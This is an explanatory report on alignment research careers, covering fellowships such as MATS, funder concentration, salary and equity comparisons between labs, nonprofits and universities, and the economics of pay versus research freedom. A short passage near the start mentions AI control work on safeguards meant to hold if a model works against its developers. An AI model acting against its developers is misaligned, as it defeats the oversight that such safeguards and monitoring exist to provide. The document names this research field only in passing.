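# Lab salaries, placement metrics and funder incentives in alignment careers

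## How alignment researchers are employed, trained and funded

Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend, and to detect when they do not. Alignment researchers work at AI companies, nonprofits, universities and government institutes, or alone on grants, and their pay varies widely across these settings. Many entered the field through a fellowship, a programme of weeks or months that pairs newcomers with a mentor on a research project. Fellowships advertise how many of their alumni find work in the field, and donors read those figures. The worry is that high company salaries and judging fellowships by job placement together push newcomers towards work that impresses hiring managers at AI companies, and away from theory and unpopular ideas.

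### What the research consists of

The UK government similarly defines alignment as steering advanced AI systems to act as people intend without harmful behaviour (*OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, 2026). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls this an open scientific problem and lists several approaches. Interpretability researchers examine a model's internal components for signs of concerning behaviour. Scalable oversight uses some AI systems to supervise others. Other groups monitor the "chain of thought", the working that a reasoning model writes out before it answers. Researchers in the young field of AI control design safeguards meant to hold even if a model is working against its developers.

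Most of this research is experimental and tends to produce legible work, meaning work whose quality an outsider can judge quickly, such as a paper with experiments or running code. Theoretical work relies mainly on argument, mathematics or conceptual analysis. Some theorists study what it means for a system to be an agent with goals, and others look for alignment methods that come with a mathematical proof. A reader may need weeks to judge the quality of such work and longer to judge whether it matters.

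Contrarian work is research that rests on assumptions that most lab safety teams reject. Ryan Kidd, co-director of the MATS fellowship, gave an example in the Cognitive Revolution interview *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. He said that much of the field's money and staff go into a plan to build AI systems that are safe enough to trust and good enough to speed up alignment research. A strong camp objects that any system able to help that much is already dangerous. Research that starts from this objection is contrarian even when it is experimental, and theoretical work can still be orthodox.

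### Where alignment researchers work

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable AI models. They pay the most, and their safety staff can work on models that outsiders cannot inspect, though this access varies. Some lab employees report little more access than academics have, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, but many researchers still believe that working on the latest models requires a job in industry.

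Researchers at nonprofits face less commercial pressure. Redwood Research is known for its work on AI control, METR measures what frontier models can do, and the Alignment Research Center works on theory. The oldest of these nonprofits, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, was founded about 25 years ago, and many researchers credit the writings of its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, with bringing them into the field. US federal agencies have shown little interest in funding alignment research, so most of these organisations depend on private donations.

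Universities give researchers the widest choice of subject and the fewest resources. Training a frontier model in 2025 took over 100,000 specialised chips, far more than a computer science department has, and the average computer science doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI, as Transformer reports. Universities still have plenty of students.

Governments have started employing alignment researchers more recently. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and also makes grants. The institute's *The Alignment Project* describes a fund that awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and several philanthropies contribute to the fund, so it combines government and lab money. In February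 2026 the UK government announced a second round for that summer, but according to the project's page, a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely.

Independent alignment researchers have no employer and support their work with grants or savings. Typical funders are Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which is smaller and supports many individuals. Independent researchers have nearly complete control over what they study, as long as a funder agrees to the next grant.

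### How newcomers enter the field

The usual route starts with an introductory course, often one from the nonprofit BlueDot Impact. A fellowship follows, perhaps a smaller one first and a more selective one later. The best fellows extend their fellowships for some months, then look for a job or a grant. Some people skip steps. Kidd advises exceptionally able people to apply for funding, move to London or the San Francisco Bay Area and start work.

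MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, formerly ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) describes itself as the largest fellowship in AI safety and has supported over 500 researchers since late 2021. It has seven tracks, including theory. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the round that begins in January 2027 runs for 12 weeks at 40 hours a week, mostly in Berkeley and London. Fellows receive $1,600 a week, or $19,200 in all, and MATS separately provides travel, housing and weekday meals.

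These terms change from round to round. The summer 2026 stipend was $15,000, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) lists $5,000 a month for a shorter programme. For the coming winter, MATS also lists $24,000 for computing power. Fellows have to justify what they spend, and Kidd said in January 2026, when the budget was $12,000, that most used far less. Fellows hold grants for independent research and are not MATS employees, so they still need to find a position when the money ends.

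Applicants to MATS choose among "streams", each built around the research agenda of one or more mentors, many of whom work at frontier labs. This choice partly settles a fellow's subject before the program starts. Fellow and mentor define a project together in the opening weeks, then meet for at least an hour a week. A research manager on MATS's staff helps when the work gets stuck. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan about halfway through and present their results at a symposium at the end.

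Fellows can then receive an extension of six or twelve months, with a stipend, housing and compute. *Applying to MATS* (2026) explains that places depend on the mentor's endorsement and a double-blind review of the fellow's work. About three quarters of fellows continue, and the extension accounts for roughly 60% of the total time fellows spend in the programme. Much of the research MATS is known for comes from this phase. The mentor therefore influences both the first project and whether the fellow gets another six months or more to pursue it.

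Labs now run their own fellowships. Anthropic advertised $3,850 a week for its cohorts starting in May and July 2026, about 2.4 times the weekly stipend at MATS. The offer also included around $15,000 a month for compute and mentorship from Anthropic researchers. According to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026), the next round lasts four months from January 2027 and requires no doctorate or published papers. The main technical requirement is strong Python programming. OpenAI (2026) announced a pilot fellowship for outside researchers that runs from September 2026 to February 2027.

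### Who pays for fellowships

Anthropic and OpenAI pay for their own programmes, while independent programmes depend on a small group of donors. Most of these donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct charity to where it does the most good.

- Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until its recent change of name, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Transformer, which also takes most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, counted more than $205 million from it since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to advanced AI.
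- Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, and Coefficient Giving advises it on its grants.
- The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money on the advice of a panel of recommenders.
- The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative was the legal home of MATS before 2024 and has since given it money.
- The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Look At Our Recent Partnerships To Support Early-Career Researchers* describes its support for MATS fellows who study how AI systems cooperate.

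MATS's *Financial Transparency* itemises every gift and shows how unevenly its funding is spread across donors. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures together gave about $20.0 million of the $20.9 million in cash donations listed for 2025, or 96%. In 2024 Coefficient Giving gave about $4.0 million of $6.2 million. Frontier labs are listed only as donors of computing credits and software access, worth an estimated $120,000 from OpenAI in 2026 and $100,000 from Google in 2025. Any influence labs have on what MATS fellows study is therefore unlikely to come through direct donations, and more likely to come through mentors and future jobs.

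### The concern as a chain of five claims

People who worry about these incentives often say the labs pay so much that everybody ends up doing lab research. That statement combines several claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

1. Frontier labs pay alignment researchers much more than other employers do. Published salary ranges, tax filings and grant sizes can support this, provided that the comparison is between people of similar experience. Nonprofits that matched lab offers would undermine it. So would a finding that most of the gap consists of company shares that staff cannot easily sell.

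2. The higher pay draws people into lab jobs that they would otherwise have turned down. The best evidence would come from people who held a lab offer and another offer at the same time, or from moves that followed a change in pay. A rising headcount at the labs proves little here, because labs also offer computing power, well-known colleagues and access to their models. If researchers who joined would have done so at a nonprofit salary, the claim fails.

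3. Fellowships count those jobs as success. Their own reports can settle this. For the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, mentors judged whether each scholar could get a job offer from a lab's safety team, but they also judged whether the scholar could publish at a top conference or found a new organisation. A programme that gives equal credit for work outside the labs weakens the claim, and MATS does include independent researchers with grants among the alumni it counts as working in AI safety.

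4. Funders reward programmes for the count. When Kidd appealed for donations towards the 2026 programmes, the first item in his list of results was the share of alumni working on AI safety. That is a sign of what MATS expects donors to care about. To show that the figure moves money, one would need the reasons that funders gave for their grants, or a pattern in which programmes with better placement figures grew faster than equally good rivals. Evidence that funders read the research themselves, or ask how many alumni would have entered the field anyway, would count against the claim.

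5. Newcomers therefore choose work that lab hiring managers like. OpenAI states a preference for empirically grounded work in its new fellowship, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). This is evidence of what one lab wants, and the claim also requires applicants to change their plans in response. Newcomers who dropped a theoretical project because they feared for their job prospects would support it. If most of them preferred experiments before they had thought about a career at all, it would lose much of its force.

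Part of the worry would remain even if the middle claims in the argument were false. A newcomer who needs a salary has reason to please hiring managers whether or not donors look at placement rates. High pay could also draw staff away from nonprofits without any fellowships. The middle claims add that programmes and funders strengthen the pull of the labs, when they might have countered it.

### Moving people and changing topics

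Incentives may change who works where or what a given person works on. Discussions of lab pay often conflate these two effects, but either can occur without the other.

When an interpretability researcher leaves a university or nonprofit for a lab and continues the same experiments, her former employer is worse off, but the field's mix of research doesn't change. Other researchers change topic without changing employer. Transformer cites a 2024 paper in which Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe described how demand for supervisors pushed some academics in language processing to take up mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's internal computations step by step. In the same article, a former OpenAI employee describes how the company's review of papers before publication affected which projects staff would start, since they could spend months on work that the company might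 not let them publish. He attributes the change of topic to publication rules, not salary.

Field-wide statistics also make it hard to tell whether individual researchers have changed direction. If 20 of 100 alignment researchers do theoretical work and 100 experimentalists then join the field, the theoretical share falls from 20% to 10%, although no theorist has left or changed subject. Admissions can have a similar effect. A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI safety undervalues founders* complained that half the people finishing a recent MATS round could not really explain why AI might threaten human survival, but allowed that they may be better machine-learning researchers than earlier cohorts. This is one person's impression, and even if it is accurate, MATS may have admitted different people, without anyone giving up an earlier interest to please a lab. Telling these cases apart requires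 following individuals and comparing what they worked on, or planned to work on, before and after the fellowship or job offer.

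## What alignment researchers earn at labs, nonprofits, universities and on grants

Anthropic and OpenAI advertise alignment jobs at roughly $300,000 to $500,000 a year, plus company shares. Two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, advertise salaries just as high but have no shares to offer. FAR.AI, another nonprofit that does technical safety research, pays less than half as much, and most fellows and doctoral students get even less. The labs therefore pay far more than FAR.AI, universities and grants, but whether they pay much more than METR or Redwood depends on what the shares turn out to be worth.

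### Salaries in job postings

The most reliable public figures come from employers' job postings. An employer usually posts one wide range and sets pay within it according to experience and location, so neither end shows what a typical recruit earns. The ranges also leave out equity (shares in the company or rights to acquire them), so a posting alone isn't enough to work out total compensation, which is salary plus bonus plus the yearly value of equity.

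Most of the lab postings are for people with some experience. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) requires only a bachelor's degree or the equivalent, but Anthropic also wants significant engineering experience and some experience of empirical AI research. For *Researcher, Alignment*, OpenAI looks for a doctorate or comparable research experience. OpenAI advertised two similar jobs in the spring, *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) and *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* (2026). OpenAI's *Researcher, Agent Safety, Training and Evaluations* has the highest starting salary figure at the company and requires no earlier work on safety.

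Google DeepMind's *Research Engineer, AGI Safety and Alignment, DeepMind* (2026) is open to engineers with three years' experience. Google (2026) also advertised a more senior role building safety into the training of its Gemini models.

Among the nonprofits, METR (2026) has merged its researcher openings into a single post. *Redwood Research*, a page on the 80,000 Hours job board, gives the same pay range for both of Redwood's research posts that show a salary. FAR.AI has advertised jobs at four levels, in *Research Engineer*, *Research Scientist*, *Senior Research Engineer* and *Research Lead*. Apollo Research offers equity as well as a salary, according to an AI-written job summary on the Effective Altruism website.

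| Employer and post | Experience | Salary per year | On top of salary | Date of posting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment science | Significant engineering experience | $350,000–$500,000 | Equity | March 2026 |
| OpenAI, alignment | Doctorate or equivalent | $295,000–$500,000 | Equity, possible bonus | Undated |
| OpenAI, misalignment research | Not specified | $295,000–$445,000 | Equity, possible bonus | April 2026 |
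| OpenAI, alignment oversight | Not specified | $250,000–$445,000 | Equity, possible bonus | May 2026 |
| OpenAI, agent safety | Strong research or engineering record | $380,000–$500,000 | Equity | Undated |
| Google DeepMind, safety engineer | Three years | $174,000–$253,000 | Equity, 15% target bonus | August 2026 |
| Google, safety training for Gemini | Senior | $262,000–$365,000 | Equity, 25% target bonus | June 2026 |
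| METR, technical staff | Experienced | $286,000–$503,000 | No equity | March 2026 |
| Redwood, empirical researcher (80,000 Hours) | Several levels | $350,000–$850,000 | No equity | Undated |
| Apollo, researcher (Effective Altruism) | Two years or more | £100,000–£200,000 (about $135,000–$270,000) | Equity | Undated |
| FAR.AI, *Research Engineer* | Not specified | $100,000–$190,000 | No equity | Undated |
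| FAR.AI, *Research Scientist* | Doctorate or several years | $120,000–$190,000 | No equity | Undated |
| FAR.AI, *Senior Research Engineer* | Senior | $150,000–$250,000 | No equity | Undated |
| FAR.AI, *Research Lead* | Team leader | $170,000–$270,000 | No equity | Undated |
| MATS fellow | Newcomer | $65,000 (12-week stipend, annualised) | Housing, meals, travel | Summer 2026 round |

METR's salary range starts about $9,000 below the range for OpenAI's alignment post and ends about $3,000 above it, so a researcher with offers from both would have little reason to prefer OpenAI on salary alone. Google DeepMind is also a frontier lab, but the salary range for its safety engineers is much closer to that of FAR.AI's senior research engineers than to METR's. Even with the full target bonus, DeepMind's safety engineers would receive about $200,000 to $291,000 before equity.

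FAR.AI's research scientists earn $175,000 a year less than OpenAI's alignment researchers at the bottom of the two pay ranges and $310,000 less at the top. Location may explain some of the gap, because FAR.AI hires remotely in most countries and sets pay partly by where people live, so its lowest salaries may go to staff far from the San Francisco Bay Area. Location can hardly explain the gap at the top, where a FAR.AI research lead can expect at most $270,000. That is below the minimum at Anthropic, at METR and for three of the four OpenAI posts.

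Nonprofits also vary widely in what they pay non-research staff. Redwood's listing offers $250,000 to $300,000 for an IT systems administrator, more than FAR.AI's maximum for a research scientist. MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026) offers $140,000 to $185,000 for collecting and analysing data on what fellows go on to do. Donors fund all three organisations, so dependence on donations does not by itself determine pay.

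METR has raised its advertised salaries. An older posting for a research scientist offered $158,000 to $365,000, while the later *(Senior) Research Engineer / Research Scientist* posting offered $250,000 to $450,000, an increase of about 58% at the bottom of the range and 23% at the top. On its *Careers* page, METR promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs", and it matches retirement contributions of up to 8% of salary.

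Anthropic's posted salary range has moved less steadily. An old listing for *Research Engineer, Alignment Science* had a range of $280,000 to $600,000. A later one, for *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science*, had a range of only $315,000 to $340,000, which widened again in 2026. The minimum rose by a quarter over the three versions, much less than METR's did.

### Kidd's estimates

Ryan Kidd of MATS described the same market to The Cognitive Revolution in January 2026. He sees offers from many employers through MATS alumni, but he spoke from memory and often qualified his figures.

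He said that a junior software engineer joining a frontier lab could expect about $350,000. He also recalled that the going rate for someone joining "off the street" had been about $370,000 a couple of years earlier, and assumed that it had since risen. He did not separate salary from equity. If he meant salary alone, his $350,000 matches the minimum in Anthropic's March posting, for a role in which the company wants significant experience. At Google DeepMind, an engineer at the top of the advertised range with a full bonus would need about $59,000 a year in shares to reach $350,000.

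His nonprofit figures are still fairly accurate. He put most METR roles at upwards of $300,000, which is close to the bottom of METR's current range. He put FAR.AI's research scientists at $100,000 to $170,000 and added that the organisation might have improved its pay. FAR.AI now advertises that job at $120,000 to $190,000.

Kidd also said he would bet that mid-level and senior staff on the labs' safety teams make over $1 million a year, though he has no private data. He made a similar guess about a few METR roles. METR's published range stops at about $503,000, but it is open to paying "much higher" for exceptional researchers. The million-dollar figure can't be confirmed or ruled out from the lab postings, because it would depend mostly on equity.

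### A safety tax or a nonprofit tax

When asked how much pay people give up to work on alignment, Kidd distinguished a "safety tax", where safety researchers earn less than other AI researchers, from a "nonprofit tax", where people earn less because their employer is a nonprofit. He thought that the nonprofit tax is real, but that people on safety teams at the labs give up no pay.

A good test of the safety tax would compare two jobs of equal seniority at one company, and Google DeepMind comes closest to providing one. Its *Frontier AI Research Scientist, DeepMind* job, which is outside the safety team, has a base salary range of $147,000 to $211,000. The safety engineer's range is 18% to 20% higher. The two jobs may be at different grades, so the comparison can't prove that safety work earns a premium, but it shows no sign of a penalty.

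OpenAI's agent safety job also fits Kidd's view. The company wants people with strong records in machine learning or quantitative research, whatever their previous subject. Such candidates could apply for jobs elsewhere in the company or at its competitors, and OpenAI would struggle to recruit them for less than those jobs pay. The salary starts at $380,000, the highest starting figure among its four safety jobs.

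The "nonprofit tax" varies more between organizations than Kidd's phrase implies. METR's salaries are now close to those at labs, and the top of Redwood's range is $350,000 above the highest salary in any lab posting in the table. FAR.AI pays lower salaries. None of the three offers equity.

Kidd mentioned that people still make a lot of money at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that works on AI capabilities. If he is right, nonprofit status alone does not explain the low pay at some safety nonprofits. He suggested that they pay less because they generally have less funding and have chosen different pay policies.

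To match lab pay, a nonprofit employing ten researchers at $400,000 each would spend $4 million a year on salaries. The same money would employ about 26 people at the middle of FAR.AI's salary range for research scientists. A donor may prefer the ten if they want the nonprofit to compete for people with lab offers, or the 26 if they think many good researchers would work for less.

### Stipends and grants

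The MATS stipend pays at a rate of $65,000 a year for summer 2026 and about $83,000 a year for the coming winter round. Free housing, weekday meals and travel add to the value of both, particularly in Berkeley and London.

Anthropic's fellowship lasts only a few months, but it pays newcomers at a rate of about $200,000 a year. That is more than the best-paid research scientists earn in permanent jobs at FAR.AI, a nonprofit. The fellowship also offers a chance of a lab job afterwards.

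Annualising a stipend assumes that the money continues all year, but a fellow who waits three months for the next grant earns nothing during that time. MATS fellows hold grants for independent research, so their stipend is a fair guide to what a new independent researcher might live on. Outside a fellowship, though, the researcher has to pay for housing, and for the health insurance and retirement savings that OpenAI and METR help their staff pay for. Project grants are harder to compare with salaries because a single award, such as one from the UK's Alignment Project, may have to cover several people and their equipment.

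### How equity works

Equity matters most at companies whose value is changing quickly. Suppose a lab offers a new researcher $800,000 in shares when each share is worth $100. Her pay then depends partly on the share price.

1. The company makes the grant. It promises her 8,000 shares ($800,000 divided by $100), and this number stays the same if the price moves.

2. The shares vest, meaning that they become hers as she continues to work there. Four years is a common period in technology companies, and many hand over nothing until the end of the first year. With equal yearly portions, she gains 2,000 shares a year. If she leaves after one year, she loses the other 6,000.

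3. She sells, if she can. Shares in a listed company trade on a stock exchange, and staff can usually sell them soon after they vest. At a private company she may have to wait for a tender offer, an occasion on which the company or its investors buy shares from staff at a set price, often with a limit on how much each person can sell. She may also wait for the company to list its own shares, after which staff commonly have to hold theirs for some months more.

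Google DeepMind researchers receive shares in its parent company, Alphabet, which they can sell easily because Alphabet is publicly traded. Alphabet does not guarantee these grants, and its board or a delegate has to approve them. Anthropic and OpenAI were still private when they advertised their posts in spring 2026. A private company's share price usually comes from its latest funding round, in which a few investors agree on what the company is worth. A researcher's shares may look very valuable at that price for years before she can sell many of them.

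Two offers with the same number of shares can also differ greatly in value and risk, depending on the form of the equity. Some companies grant options, which are rights to buy shares later at a price fixed on the day of the grant. If our researcher held options to buy 8,000 shares at $100 each, she would gain nothing with the price still at $100. At $300, she would gain $200 a share, or $1.6 million in all. If she held 8,000 full shares instead, they would be worth $800,000 at $100 each and $2.4 million at $300.

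### One researcher over four years

The example below compares one researcher's pay in four jobs. The lab and the higher-paying nonprofit both pay her $400,000, which is within the pay ranges for Anthropic, OpenAI's alignment post and METR. The lower-paying nonprofit pays $155,000, the middle of FAR.AI's range for research scientists, and grants bring in $65,000. Anthropic and OpenAI do not advertise how much equity they give, so the $800,000 in shares is an assumption. In the last column, the share price triples shortly after she joins and stays at that level.

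| Position | Salary or grant per year | Four-year total, share price unchanged | Four-year total, share price tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab, with 8,000 shares | $400,000 | $2.4 million | $4.0 million |
| Well-paid nonprofit | $400,000 | $1.6 million | $1.6 million |
| Lower-paid nonprofit | $155,000 | $620,000 | $620,000 |
| Continuous grants | $65,000 | $260,000 | $260,000 |

These totals ignore tax, pay rises and any further shares the lab might grant her. They also assume she can sell all her shares at the stated price. If the shares became worthless, she would end up with $1.6 million, the same as at the well-paid nonprofit.

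If the share price stays steady, the lab pays a researcher 50% more than the well-paid nonprofit does. If the price triples, the lab pays two and a half times as much, although neither employer has changed its salary. Her yearly income at the lab is then $1 million, with $400,000 from salary and $600,000 from newly vested shares. Kidd's guess about mid-level staff could therefore be right even if no lab had ever offered an alignment researcher a million-dollar package.

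A colleague who joins after the rise earns less for the same job. At $300 a share, an $800,000 grant buys about 2,667 shares, so he earns $600,000 a year while she earns $1 million. A nonprofit would need $600,000 to recruit him, which is within Redwood's posted range, and $1 million to recruit her, which is above it. If she left after one year, she would also give up 6,000 unvested shares, worth $1.8 million at the new price.

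Rising valuations therefore do more to keep researchers at a lab than to attract new ones, unless recruits expect the price to rise again. They also make the pay gap hard to give as one number, because it depends on when each person joined. Some staff may donate part of the money, and Anthropic matches certain donations of equity, which gives staff who want to support charities another reason to value their equity.

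### Universities and the wider AI industry

Universities pay early-career researchers less than other established employers do. PhD stipends are a small fraction of OpenAI salaries, and a doctoral student in alignment could expect a large raise even by moving to FAR.AI.

The best-known figures on AI pay concern a much smaller group. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *How Sky-High AI Pay Warps Science*, cite a reported offer by Meta of $250 million over four years to a researcher who had co-founded a start-up that trained AI agents to use computers. That is $62.5 million a year, or 125 times the highest salary in Anthropic's alignment posting. Such an offer shows how much a company will pay for one person it badly wants, and has little bearing on what safety teams pay.

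Sanders and Schneier argue that such sums may lead lower-paid experts to reconsider their careers. As evidence that universities are already losing people, they cite a 2025 paper that used a model based on nearly seven million papers to estimate who moves to industry. Researchers about five years into their careers whose work was among the most cited were an estimated 100 times more likely to move in the following year than those ten years in with average citations.

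That ratio combines the effects of being younger and being highly cited, so it does not show how much either matters alone. It also covers AI and machine learning as a whole. Young stars may leave for computing power or colleagues as well as for money, and a model of job moves cannot separate these motives without further evidence.

Smith (2026), in *Top 1% of AI Industry Researchers Now Earn $1.5M More Annually*, reports that the top 1% of publishing AI scientists in industry earn about $1.5 million a year more than comparable academics, a gap supposedly five times as large as in 2001. The article is AI-generated and relays a post by Wharton professor Ethan Mollick about what academics give up for the freedom to publish openly. It doesn't identify the underlying study or its method, so the figure remains unconfirmed. The figure also covers only the top 1% of publishing scientists, while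 most alignment newcomers are choosing among jobs that pay far less.

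## How pay affects the jobs and research questions people choose

Higher pay draws researchers into lab jobs only if they value the extra money more than what they give up for it. In the best-known study of this trade-off, biologists accepted roughly 20% less pay for the freedom to publish. If alignment researchers have similar preferences, a nonprofit that pays as much as METR can compete with a lab's salary, but FAR.AI's pay is too low. With shares included, the lab's offer could be better than either nonprofit's.

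### Compensating differentials

In economics, a compensating differential is the extra pay that makes up for an unattractive feature of a job, such as danger or a ban on publishing. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach distinguish this differential, which emerges across a whole labour market, from the premium that a particular person would demand to take the job.

A researcher with two offers faces the same trade-off. Let L be the yearly pay at a frontier lab, N the yearly pay at a nonprofit, and V the yearly sum of money that the nonprofit's greater freedom is worth to her. She takes the nonprofit job if

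N + V > L, which is the same as V > L − N.

If a lab offers a researcher $50,000 more than a nonprofit, but the nonprofit gives her more freedom, she goes to the nonprofit if she values that freedom at $70,000 and to the lab if she values it at $30,000.

V differs from person to person, so a lab that wants to hire 10 out of 100 researchers can choose the 10 who care least about freedom, and they may need no premium. A lab that wants 60 has to raise its offer until it attracts people who care much more about freedom.

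### How much pay scientists give up to publish

Average salaries are a poor guide to how much pay scientists give up for the freedom to publish, because the ablest scientists tend to get both higher pay and more freedom. Suppose a brilliant biologist turns down $110,000 at a secretive company for $90,000 at one that lets her publish, while a weaker colleague turns down $60,000 at the open company for $75,000 at the secretive one. Comparing their salaries would suggest that open companies pay more, although the open company offered each of them less.

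Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this problem by comparing job offers made to the same person. He surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral posts at leading universities and medical centres and looking for long-term jobs. Sixty-six of them had more than one offer, for a total of 164 offers. For each offer, he recorded the salary, whether the employer allowed publishing, how strongly it encouraged publishing, and whether the recruit could continue her existing research.

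Across all the offers, the more open employers paid slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. Among offers made to the same person, the more open employers paid less. In the lecture notes *Scientific workforce*, Williams (2015) gives this estimate as a fall of 0.19 in the logarithm of salary and rounds it to a 20% discount, though it works out to about 17%. The pattern held when Stern left out academic jobs, so low university pay does not explain it. Offers with better colleagues or more choice of projects also paid less.

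Scientists may value openness even more than the discount suggests. In Stern's model, a company also profits from open science, for instance because its staff learn of useful discoveries sooner, and it shares some of that profit with them. His equation for pay is

w = γβ + γ(φb − a)S

- w is the salary offered.
- γ (gamma) is the scientist's ability.
- β (beta) is what each unit of ability is worth to any company.
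- S is 1 if the company practises open science and 0 if it does not.
- b is the extra value that an open company gets from each unit of ability.
- φ (phi), between 0 and 1, is the share of that extra value that the scientist wins in bargaining.
- a is the value she places on openness, again per unit of ability.

Open companies pay a scientist less than secretive ones only if she values openness more than her share of what the company gains from it. For example, if she values openness at $90,000, she would give up that much pay to work at an open company. But if the company gains $60,000 from openness and gives her half, that $30,000 reduces the pay gap to $60,000.

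Williams also points out that a scientist may accept lower pay in order to publish, then use the publications to get a better job. In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach expect such people to ask for higher wages later or leave. An alignment newcomer who takes a modest nonprofit salary and publishes experiments may be preparing to apply to Anthropic, so her choice is weak evidence that she values independence.

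### Differences between scientists

Data on 66 biologists from more than twenty years ago are a thin basis for predictions about alignment researchers. A larger survey, Sauermann and Roach's *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), found a similar average but very wide differences. It asked over 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering who were about to look for work to choose among hypothetical jobs. The median candidate wanted 18% more pay to give up publishing, according to Harvard Business Review's *Scientists Require Higher Pay If They're Not Allowed to Publish* (2015), but 24% put no value on publishing. Among those most likely to seek research jobs in industry, more than a third would have given it up without extra pay, while some candidates would hardly have done so at any price.

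People who wanted recognition from their peers or hoped to contribute to society asked for more pay to take a job that didn't allow publishing. So did those who thought they were very able or had trained at top institutions. These candidates were also more expensive to hire when the job allowed publishing, so a nonprofit can't count on getting the best researchers cheaply by offering them freedom to publish.

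Labs and nonprofits may also attract different people. Roach and Sauermann (2010) surveyed over 400 doctoral students for *A taste for science?* and found that those who preferred industry cared less about independence, publishing and basic research, and more about salary and access to resources. In *How much does it cost to be a scientist?*, the pay gap between academic and industrial scientists shrank from 28% to 13% once the analysis allowed for self-selection and personal characteristics. Some of the pay gap between FAR.AI and OpenAI may likewise reflect who works there, so a FAR.AI researcher could not necessarily earn OpenAI's salary by moving.

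These preferences can change during training. Lab Manager's *One-Third of PhDs Lose Interest in Academic Careers* reports that Roach and Sauermann also followed 854 doctoral students at 39 US universities. At the start, 80% were interested in an academic career, but a third of those had lost interest entirely by the time they neared graduation. A lab employee who cares little about academic freedom may therefore have cared a lot about it when she entered the field.

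### A break-even example

Suppose a lab offers a researcher $350,000, and she values the freedom to publish at 20% of that, or $70,000 a year. She would accept any offer above $280,000 from an employer that gives her that freedom. A nonprofit offering $300,000, which is near the bottom of METR's range, could compete despite paying 14% less than the lab. An offer of $170,000, which is within FAR.AI's range for research scientists, is 51% below the lab's, and she would accept it only if she valued the freedom at more than $180,000 a year.

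The example leaves out equity, and even a small amount changes the result. If the lab adds shares worth $25,000 a year, its package comes to $375,000, and 20% of that is $75,000, so the $300,000 offer only breaks even. The $800,000 grant assumed earlier adds $200,000 a year. The researcher might well discount shares she can't yet sell, but the nonprofit offer would be better for her only if she valued them at less than an eighth of their stated value.

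It also treats freedom to publish as all or nothing. Labs do publish alignment research, so a researcher who expects a lab to release most of her papers would give up much less than 20% of her pay to be free to publish the rest. A theorist whose subject no lab will support might give up far more, because she would have to abandon that subject to work at a lab.

A fixed percentage is also doubtful. At this level of pay, 20% is $70,000, which is more than a full year of the MATS stipend at the summer 2026 rate. Someone with savings may be happy to give up that much or more, but someone with debts or children may not. Income tax also narrows the difference in take-home pay.

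### What labs offer besides money

*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives computing power as one reason AI researchers have moved to companies, which produced 90% of notable AI models in 2024. Labs also offer some staff access to unreleased models, and a safety researcher inside a company may be able to influence when and how it releases a product.

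Good colleagues also matter to people choosing jobs. The biologists in Stern's study tended to get lower pay from employers who offered them, but a frontier lab can offer both good colleagues and high pay. The pay discount Stern found may therefore be a poor guide to the choice between a lab and a nonprofit.

A lab job can also be safer than a grant. Researchers from abroad often need an employer to sponsor a work visa, which an independent grant usually can't do. Established academics may risk little by trying a lab. Jewish World Review's *AI poaching* reports that the economists Chad Jones and Anton Korinek joined Anthropic while on leave from their universities, and also mentions the appeal of working on an urgent problem. Before ChatGPT, many labs let professors keep part-time university posts. Professors interviewed in Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025)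 disagree about whether this has become rarer.

All this makes the effect of pay hard to isolate. Let K be the yearly sum that a lab's other attractions are worth to a researcher. She now takes the nonprofit job only if

N + V > L + K.

Suppose two researchers each turn down $300,000 at a nonprofit for $350,000 at a lab, and both value the nonprofit's freedom at $30,000. The first values nothing about the lab except the money, so she would have accepted $325,000 from the nonprofit. The second values the lab's models and computing power at $90,000 and would have refused any nonprofit offer below $410,000. The higher pay changed the first researcher's choice but not the second's, though an outsider would see the same move in both cases.

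METR's recent increase in advertised pay offers a way to tell such people apart. If many more candidates with lab offers chose METR after the increase, low pay was probably deterring such candidates before. Another way is to use Sauermann and Roach's method and ask alignment researchers to choose among hypothetical jobs that differ only in salary or only in computing power. Sauermann and Roach surveyed science and engineering students in general, and probably few of them were choosing between a frontier lab and an alignment nonprofit.

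### AI researchers who left universities

Better data exist on AI researchers as a whole. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census Bureau data on the jobs and earnings of 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. The paper also reports the $1.5 million pay gap for the top 1% that Smith relayed, so a large study supports that figure.

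Pay at the very top of industry rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million in 2015 dollars, while the top academic salaries rose only from $301,000 to $392,000, according to *Attention and Money Is All You Need*, a research summary from the Becker Friedman Institute. Researchers who moved permanently to industry eventually earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia. Those who stayed in academia therefore earned about 39% less than those who left, a gap nearly twice Stern's discount. An academic with the preferences of Stern's biologists would have had good reason to leave.

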